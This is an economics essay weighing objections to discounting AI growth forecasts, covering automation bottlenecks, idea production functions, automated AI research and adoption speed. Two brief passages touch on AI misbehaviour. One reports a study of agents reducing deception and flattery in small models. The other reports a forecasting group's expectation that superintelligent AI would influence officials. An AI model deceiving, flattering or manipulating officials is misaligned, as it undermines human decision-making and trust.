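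Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. Computer chips hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If people could easily replace other things with computing, its share would have grown as it got cheaper, so the decline suggests that computing mostly needs other tasks alongside it. But these computers could take over relatively few of those tasks, so the evidence may not hold for AI.

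### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their data, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared.

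These results support the first two premises, but they also show that automation can continue for decades without speeding up growth. Businesses have been replacing labour with capital for at least 70 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute most productivity growth to this. Yet growth stayed near 2 percent a year because the tasks people still did limited the gains from automating the others. On their account, growth can rise above its historical range only if AI automates tasks faster than earlier machines did or automates all the remaining ones.

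Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a weakness in their accounting. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The 87 percent estimate also depends on the elasticity, falling to 57 percent at 0.1 and rising to 134 percent at 0.5. All of these numbers are less certain than the claim that automation mattered a great deal.

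The results of their simulations depend on how quickly machines improve. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent in updated figures that Jones presented in May 2026. In this fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 and the model breaks down, unless some essential tasks always require people. The scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

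If 5 percent of tasks can never be automated, making the other 95 percent free multiplies output by 3.6. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for tasks that people will keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of those tasks growth requires. The elasticity would then stop mattering, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and it assumes that this pattern carries over to physical work. That is a large assumption, since most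 of the progress it cites has been in work done on a screen. It rightly points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of what AI now does.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model, unlike Erdil and Besiroglu's, has no digital workers whose numbers grow through investment. It also spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, although firms have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Both changes would probably make the acceleration come sooner, but they give no reason to think that the last human tasks will be easy to automate.

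Physical tasks also limit how much growth the objection can support. On the estimates above, AI that automated all thinking but no manual work would make the economy perhaps a fifth or four-fifths larger. Spread over a decade, a gain of 19 percent adds about 1.8 points to annual growth, which is more than most economists expect but far below 10 or 30 percent. The endless growth in the simple model also requires capable robots.

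### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. They can produce a short-term explosion themselves with an extended version of a model that they teach to undergraduates. Their doubts concern the next 10 to 15 years, when in their view double-digit growth would require all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
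2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption is the least obvious. GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in different products, weighted by what people spend on them. Suppose the output of automated products grows by 20 percent a year and the output of everything else by 1 percent. If people spend half their money on the automated products, the economy grows by 10.5 percent. If those products become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, it grows by 2.9 percent, even though their output is rising as fast as before. Something similar has happened with computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, total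 factor productivity in the American computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, while in the economy as a whole it grew far more slowly.

Most of the other assumptions correspond to a term in the growth formula, s × B − depreciation. If weak demand led firms to invest 15 percent of output instead of 25 percent, growth in the earlier example would fall from 7.5 to 2.5 percent. Cyberattacks that destroyed an extra 5 percent of capital every year would reduce growth by the same amount. Automated research would increase growth by raising B.

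The formula also gives a reason to doubt that all five assumptions are necessary. If B is 0.6 instead of 0.5, growth is 10 percent without any progress in technology, so a fully automated economy could reach double-digit growth without the fifth assumption. A few cyber incidents would be expensive but wouldn't necessarily prevent a boom. The first two assumptions are much harder to do without, and they are the ones that bottleneck tasks cast doubt on. Ten to 15 years is also a short time to equip an entire economy with robots.

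### The bottleneck that computers avoided

Some sceptics agree that AI differs from earlier technology but expect the difference to reduce its effect on growth. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), points out that computers mainly made it faster to calculate and find information, and that people could rely on the results. A spreadsheet could pass on a mistake in its inputs, but its arithmetic was correct, and a book found online had the same contents as the library copy.

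AI produces the memo, the legal brief or the computer program itself, and its mistakes can look right. Someone accountable for the result has to check it, which takes time and the same expertise that AI is supposed to replace. Frey calls this the verification tax. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and AI produces a draft immediately. If checking the draft takes four hours, the lawyer can finish two and a half times as many briefs. If checking takes eleven hours, writing the brief without AI would have been faster.

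Frey cites two experiments with opposite results. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent on average, and by much more for novices. But experienced programmers working on their own software projects took about 19 percent longer when they used AI. Frey says the results differed because support workers had standardised tasks with answers that were easy to judge, while the programmers spent much of their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

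The programming trial used tools from early 2025, which are now badly out of date. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, as Jones mentioned in the May talk. An exam is easy to mark, though, so this result also fits Frey's theory. The more general problem with the theory is that people also make plausible mistakes, and firms do not redo all their employees' work. If AI becomes more reliable than a good employee, firms can check it about as lightly. Frey replies in effect that the stakes are also rising, because an AI agent that moves money or deletes a database can do more harm than a chatbot that invents a paragraph.

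Checking AI's work is a bottleneck task, in Jones and Tonetti's terms, and it grows as AI produces more. This is a good reason to expect a slow start in law, medicine and finance, but a weaker reason to expect low growth in the long run, because checking is a form of thinking and AI may learn to do it.

### Did computers already automate thinking?

Machines have already automated some kinds of thinking. They do the arithmetic once done by people whose job title was "computer", and software has since taken over much of the work of typists and travel agents. If automating thinking were enough to change the growth rate, it should have done so by now. In a passage quoted by the Conversable Economist, Jones notes that an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

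According to Jones, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Faster calculation made that decision more valuable. On this view, AI continues an old process. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model it as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago and runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips.

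The remaining difference is that AI might also choose the matrix. Earlier machines took over some of the mental tasks in a job, and the person who did the rest often benefited. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that it was time to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the many tasks they do besides reading scans. A taxi driver is less protected, because a self-driving car does nearly the whole job.

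For forecasters, the relevant distinction is therefore between partial and complete automation. An AI that does 80 percent of the work in most jobs belongs in the same reference class as the computer, however clever it is, and the record of earlier technologies is a fair guide to it. That record is not a fair guide to AI and robots that together do all the work in most jobs, though it still offers some guidance on how long the last part takes to automate. For example, self-driving cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later most drivers are still human.

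## Is AI different because it can automate invention?

The second objection to discounting AI forecasts is that AI can do research as well as automate the production of things people already know how to make. New technologies of every kind would then arrive sooner. Economists can partly test this claim because they have measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving.

### From hybrid corn to machine learning

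The economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as an invention of this kind. American farmers began planting hybrids in the 1930s. Breeders made them by crossing unlike strains, and they yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to develop separate ones for each area. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, later applied his approach to the improved crop varieties that spread through developing countries.

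Economists now use the term "method of invention" for any technology that makes further inventions easier to find. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern discussed in 2019 whether machine learning is one. Baily and colleagues ask the same about generative AI, and compare it with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb gave workplaces a one-time productivity gain when they installed it. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, had a longer effect, because factories first replaced steam-driven belts with electric motors, then found they could rearrange their machines, and each change brought a further gain. The microscope made research itself more efficient.

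Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They also expect a method of invention, such as the microscope, to produce a sustained rise in productivity growth. This second claim is less certain because it depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### The idea production function

Growth economists often describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

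growth rate of ideas = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, keeping growth steady requires research effort to double whenever the stock of ideas doubles.

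While people do the research, R depends on how many of them society trains and pays. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when software does it. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in step with the results of research. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

growth rate of ideas = constant × A^(λ − β)

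Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas makes it grow 41 percent faster. With β at 2, the same doubling halves its growth rate, even though the number of AI researchers also doubles.

The ratio λ/β is easier to measure than either exponent. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort over a long period of steady growth. Growth can accelerate only if this ratio is above one.

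### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of research effort with its results across the American economy. They found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growing at the same rate. In their data, productivity grows by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 percent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a β of more than 3 when λ is 1. The estimate is 3.4 in their working paper and 3.1 in the published version.

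Both values are far above the threshold. With β at 3.4, doubling both the stock of ideas and research effort would reduce growth to about a fifth of its earlier rate. A lower λ would not prevent this slowdown, because the data determine only the ratio of β to λ, so β would fall in proportion.

The average hides large differences between fields. In the mid-1980s, each clinical trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was below one. In computer chips, each improvement has made the next only slightly harder. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but density has grown by about 35 percent a year, so Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only 0.2.

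### When AI does AI research

AI companies already use AI to develop better AI, and software research may be more like chip research than breast cancer research. The table below combines estimates for software from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) with ratios from Bloom and colleagues' working paper.

| What improves | Doublings per doubling of research effort |
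|---|---|
| Corn yields | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Productivity of the American economy | 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Sales of publicly traded companies | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Density of computer chips | 5 |

The software estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and 0.4 to 3.6 for one of the two computer vision estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it needs to grow.

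Tadepalli argues that a single ratio is not enough, because a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace an outstanding one. In the model, software has to improve in both efficiency, which is how much work a computer does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers will be idle until people finish the remaining tasks. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks.

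AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers in AI laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The resulting ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and gets a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from a wide range of published estimates and from a period when people still did most of the research.

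The calculation also leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for training and experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that shortages of computing and data could slow software progress. Progress could also slow because a million AI researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Its author still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but later.

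Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, progress cannot become infinitely fast at a finite date, as it does in some models, though it could still be faster than exponential for a while. However, Ord treats the equation as something of a lower bound, because it counts only cheaper AI researchers and not cleverer ones.

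### Adding automated production

Even if AI research took off, most of the economy would still have a ratio of about 0.3. But this ratio leaves out spending. Automating production helps make the economy richer, so it can spend more on AI researchers.

In the textbook economy where output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), doubling the level of technology eventually raises output 2.8 times, because the extra income also pays for more machines. If AI does all research and spending on it rises in proportion to output, growth accelerates when

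λ > β × (1 − machines' share of production)

The machines' share is the exponent on K, which is one third in this economy. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, the threshold it would have to exceed is 71 percent. Automating research without automating more of production therefore leaves the economy well below the threshold. Automating three quarters of production as well would take it past the threshold, even with ideas becoming harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. The condition is stricter if the tasks left to people are bottlenecks.

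In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general condition for explosive growth in an economy with many kinds of research, where progress in one field can make research in another more productive. Growth explodes if these links and the extra money for research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all of software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

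The simulation is a serious challenge to using the economy-wide β to rule out explosive growth, because fast progress in software can make up for slow progress elsewhere. But it assumes that software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough, so the dispute is still about the speed of automation.

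### Why microscopes and computers did not raise growth for good

People have been finding better ways to invent for centuries. Microscopes and telescopes let scientists see things nobody had seen, companies set up permanent research laboratories, and computers took over calculations that would have taken a person a lifetime. Yet output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. If those advances did not raise the growth rate, AI might not either.

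One explanation is that, in the idea production function, a new instrument raises δ, the productivity of researchers, only once. Suppose ideas grow by 1.5 percent a year and an instrument immediately doubles every researcher's productivity. Growth jumps to 3 percent, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. With β at 3.4, growth falls to 2 percent after about 14 years and then gradually approaches 1.5 percent. Technology ends up 23 percent better than it would have been without the instrument.

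On this account, the microscope had the same kind of one-time effect as the light bulb, spread over a longer period, contrary to what Baily and colleagues suggest. A series of such tools may have helped keep growth at 2 percent as ideas became harder to find, without pushing it higher. An AI tool that made human researchers two or even ten times as productive would belong in the same reference class. A permanent tenfold increase in their productivity would eventually double the level of technology, a very large gain, but growth would still return to its old rate.

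Feedback loops are not new either. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have such loops and distinguishes them from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chips had a low enough β for acceleration, but they did not do the research, so companies had to hire more and more engineers.

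An AI that does research would supply R as well as raise δ, while a tool like a microscope can only raise δ. This difference is the strongest part of the second objection, but it applies only if AI does nearly all the work of research. If AI only assists researchers, the historical record remains a fair guide to its impact, as it does in production.

### Bottlenecks in the laboratory

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much of research AI would have to take over. (Charles Jones, who models automation and growth, is a different economist.) People account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest. If every machine in the laboratory became infinitely good at its tasks, the rate of progress would rise at most by a factor of

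1 / (2/3 × share of today's human research tasks left to people)²

The square reflects an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between research tasks, so slow tasks strongly limit overall progress. If people kept all their present tasks, even infinitely good machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. The limit rises to 4 times if machines take over a quarter of those tasks, 9 times if they take over half, and 225 times if they take over 90 percent.

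These limits assume that telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators become infinitely productive too. If AI can improve only half of the equipment side of research and takes over no human tasks, progress speeds up by at most 44 percent. By the same method, AI that did 90 percent of the human tasks but could improve only half of the equipment would speed up progress by a factor of about 18 instead of 225.

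Benjamin Jones bases the elasticity on earlier estimates covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so they may not carry over to machines. History also gives reason to expect a low elasticity. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, won its developers a Nobel Prize, but it has not made drug design as a whole much faster.

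For example, suppose designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes ten. If AI designs it instantly, the company finishes in ten years instead of twelve. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing a question, forming an idea, designing a solution and testing it, and finds that AI currently helps most with design. In drug development, the bottleneck then moves to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Software developers, by contrast, can do almost every stage on a computer, including testing.

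Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get overall research productivity. Taken literally, this formula implies that making design a thousand times more productive would make the entire process a thousand times more productive, which is more optimistic than the drug example. Benjamin Jones's formula fits the clinical trials better.

Slow fields can hold back the economy a second time through bottlenecks in production. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. But even a much smaller acceleration would greatly raise living standards in the long run. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times today's level instead of 15 times.

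### What AI has discovered so far

Benjamin Jones's model leaves the most room for AI in mathematics, because the work is almost entirely thinking. Results from 2026 fit that prediction. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts describes AI solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimization.

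These proofs show that AI can do original research at the highest level. They are much weaker evidence about research in general, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof within hours or days, while a chemist has to make a promising molecule and test it.

AI agents have also worked on AI itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work is closer than mathematics to the feedback loop that Ord and Tadepalli model. But people had already defined the failures and could measure them, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The experiment did not test whether the agents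 could choose the right problem to work on.

For a time, economists also seemed to have strong evidence from industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with the help of AI, and that patent filings rose by 39 percent and product innovation by 17 percent. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal, so these numbers are not usable as evidence. Their loss matters because few studies had even appeared to follow AI's contribution from the laboratory to new products.

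The best large-scale evidence is less direct. Oettl reports on a study of 41 million natural science papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. Some of this difference may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study also found that AI use was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less follow-on engagement between scientists. If AI draws researchers towards questions with plentiful data, counting papers will overstate how much it speeds up discovery.

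### From a discovery to higher output

A discovery adds to GDP only when it leads to cheaper production or to products that people pay for. The proof about matrix multiplication could be very valuable to mathematicians without making computers faster, even though computers multiply matrices constantly, especially when they run AI. The exponent describes what happens as matrices become extremely large, and earlier algorithms with low exponents were slower than ordinary ones at the sizes people use.

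Hybrid corn was much easier to turn into output, and it still took decades. Breeders had the basic method by 1918, but good hybrids didn't reach the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, until the early 1930s, or the South until the mid-1940s. Each region needed its own hybrids, and seed companies started where they expected the largest profits. Farmers were also cautious, and almost none planted their whole crop with hybrid seed the first time. AI could shorten breeding, but a field trial would still take a growing season.

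The size of the gain also depends on how much of the economy the discovery affects. If corn accounted for 2 percent of GDP, a 20 percent higher yield from the same land and labour would raise GDP by about 0.4 percent, and only once. Lasting growth requires a steady supply of such discoveries across many industries.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses census data on American companies since 1977 to study discovery and output separately, counting patents as ideas. Companies now obtain more patents per dollar of research than in the 1970s. A company that doubled its research spending obtained about 20 percent more patents at the start of the period and about 39 percent more by the 2010s. Patents have also remained a good predictor of growth in sales per worker, but the growth that a company's own patents do not explain has weakened.

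Patents are an imperfect measure, since many ideas are never patented. But if Fort and colleagues are right, Bloom and colleagues' β of more than 3 partly reflects obstacles outside research, because they treat growth in output as growth in ideas. AI might then find new ideas more easily than that estimate implies, but those obstacles would still hold back output.

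## Will AI spread faster because the digital infrastructure already exists?

The third objection is that AI will spread much faster than steam and electricity, which took decades. Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued this in a report he wrote as a visiting fellow at Google. Stackpole summarises his argument in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*. Electricity needed transmission networks before anyone could benefit from it, and users of most earlier technologies also had to wait for further inventions. AI needs only internet-connected devices, which most people and firms already have. Users also don't have to learn a programming language, because they can give AI instructions in ordinary words.

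McAfee's argument concerns timing, which affects the growth rate. A technology that eventually makes the economy 10 percent larger adds about 0.24 percentage points to annual growth if the gain takes 40 years, and about 0.96 points if it takes 10 years.

### Why steam and electricity were slow

The economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to adopt electricity in a 1990 paper on dynamos and computers. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another 20 years to reach half. Electricity was expensive at first, and factory owners had little reason to scrap steam engines and buildings that still worked.

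In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Engineers and managers had to learn how to design such factories, and many owners waited to switch until they needed a new building anyway. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

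Steam power spread slowly for a different reason, the inefficiency of early engines. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked after 1850, at about 0.4 percentage points a year. Early engines burned so much coal that waterwheels were often cheaper, and steam power spread widely only after engineers developed more efficient high-pressure engines.

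### Which delays does the internet remove?

| Cause of delay | Steam and electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Firms needed engines, power lines and motors | Most firms already have computers and internet connections |
| Skills | Firms needed mechanics and electricians | People can give instructions in plain language |
| Improvements | Owners had to buy better engines | Better models arrive over the same connection |
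| Old equipment | Owners kept factories that still worked | Firms keep old software and databases that still work |
| Reorganisation | Managers had to redesign factories | Managers have to redesign jobs and procedures |

The internet lets people adopt improvements much sooner. A mill owner might keep an inefficient engine for decades, but software developers who pay to use Anthropic's models switch almost entirely to the latest one within two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*.

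Access is less complete than McAfee suggests. Users have the devices, but AI runs in data centres, and companies are still building many of those. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and pushed up the price of memory chips. Limited data-centre capacity matters little to someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but it could hold back a firm that wants thousands of AI agents working around the clock.

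The internet doesn't replace old equipment or reorganise firms. McAfee accepts the point about reorganisation, and expects AI's deepest effects on work to come when people use it to reimagine entire organisations. His argument is therefore strong for the first gains from AI, which resemble those from replacing a steam engine with a motor, but weaker for the larger gains that depend on redesigning the work.

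Companies seem to be having this trouble already. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that individual workers report productivity gains but their companies see hardly any. AI has made it faster to write code, for example, but not to work out what to do with it. Some banks have also postponed major changes because they fear hackers, or having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want. These anecdotes come from executives and consultants, and consultants make money from reorganising companies, but the anecdotes closely match David's account of electricity.

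### Is AI spreading faster than the historical trend?

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with earlier technologies, using data on the share of American households that had electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods. In its fitted trends, the time a technology took to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. The trends implied that a technology released in 2022, as ChatGPT was, would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Just under two years after ChatGPT's release, 10 percent of Americans were using it every week, and about six months later 30 percent were.

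The comparison has several weaknesses. The historical data measure household ownership, while the ChatGPT figures measure weekly use by individuals. Epoch estimated those figures from website traffic and the company's worldwide totals. Epoch also included only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of households. This excludes technologies that stalled at a lower level, such as 40 percent, and the internet, which had not reached 70 percent when the data ended in 2005. The starting date is also debatable, though counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would add only two years.

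The trend towards faster adoption appears only after technologies reach 10 percent of households. Technologies from around 2000 took about as long to reach that level as those from around 1900. In these data, a century of better infrastructure did not speed up early adoption, so ChatGPT's fast start does not continue an old trend. The most likely explanation for that start is that people could try ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned, which supports McAfee's argument better than the trend does.

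None of these weaknesses is large enough to explain why ChatGPT reached 10 percent adoption more than four times as fast as the trend implied, so it did spread unusually quickly. But household ownership and weekly use don't measure how much a technology adds to output. Electricity, for example, reached many factories well before it transformed them.

### From access to adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, propose in *AI as Normal Technology* that people think about AI as they do about electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but slow. In their framework, researchers first develop a method, companies turn it into products, and individuals start using them. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, large language models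 are the method, AI code editors are the product, and people who use these editors to make simple apps are the early adopters.

Each stage has its own delays, and the internet mostly speeds up the delivery of products to users. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Everyone who paid had access, but most people did not change their habits until OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically.

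They are also unimpressed by a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. They consider the comparison unfair because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT seemed to have only 200 million users a year later, a sign that growth slows once the curious have tried it. But growth picked up again, and ChatGPT had 500 million users by April 2025, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Only 20 million of them paid, and the share who paid had fallen since early 2024.

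Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers did, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that people use AI much less intensively. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If workers got a quarter more done in those hours, overall productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

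A free product spreads faster than an expensive one, so low prices are part of the case for a short delay. But they also mean that counting users exaggerates AI's progress compared with the computer's, because someone who bought a computer in 1984 probably meant to use it, while a person who tries a free chatbot once may never return.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster because people must decide whether to adopt a new use of AI as soon as they hear about it, whereas high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet.

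In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), the economist Robin Hanson replies to McAfee that adding economic value with AI takes far more than language and an internet connection, and that many people who have tried have found it hard. Steam, electricity and personal computers all required firms to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, and enthusiasts in the late 1990s wrongly expected the internet to be an exception. Hanson expects AI to take decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth.

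Hanson admits that he does not follow the technical details of AI closely, and he thinks he does not need to in order to see the big picture. In Kahneman and Tversky's formula, that amounts to setting r at zero and forecasting the class average. This would be reasonable if enthusiasts' arguments had never helped to predict how quickly a technology would spread. But McAfee names specific causes of delay, and some of them no longer exist. A forecaster can expect less delay from those causes and still expect reorganisation to be slow.

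### Do the keenest adopters set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor found that institutions making important decisions about people, for example by predicting crime, mostly still used decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads.

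A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion on a treatment plan can type it in. The AI Futures Project cites studies in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It argues that AI is similar enough to a person to fit into existing work, so a lawyer might consult it as they would a paralegal.

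Estimates of AI use among doctors depend heavily on the question and the sample. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 said they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Most uses in that survey were more routine, such as transcribing dictated notes.

The comparison with a paralegal is the best reply to David's account of electricity. Firms already know how to give work to new employees, so an AI that could do a whole job might require no more reorganisation than a new recruit. But this assumes AI more capable and reliable than most firms were using when the AI Futures Project wrote. Replacing one worker at a time also resembles connecting an electric motor to a factory's existing belts without reorganising the factory.

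Whether the fastest adopters matter most also depends on the outcome being considered. For GDP growth, the slower ones matter too. If firms that produce a tenth of GDP double their productivity and the rest don't improve, GDP rises by 10 percent. To raise it further, the leading firms must win customers and workers from the others, which takes years. The AI Futures Project is more interested in AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can adopt their own models at once, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not stop them from automating AI research. That is a good point, but its economic importance depends on the second objection, about automating invention.

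The two sides also disagree about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help with bureaucracy, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better technology can't overcome them. Each side seems right about some obstacles. AI can connect old databases and suggest a new way to organise an office, but it can't decide who is legally liable for a mistake.

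### How many people and firms use AI?

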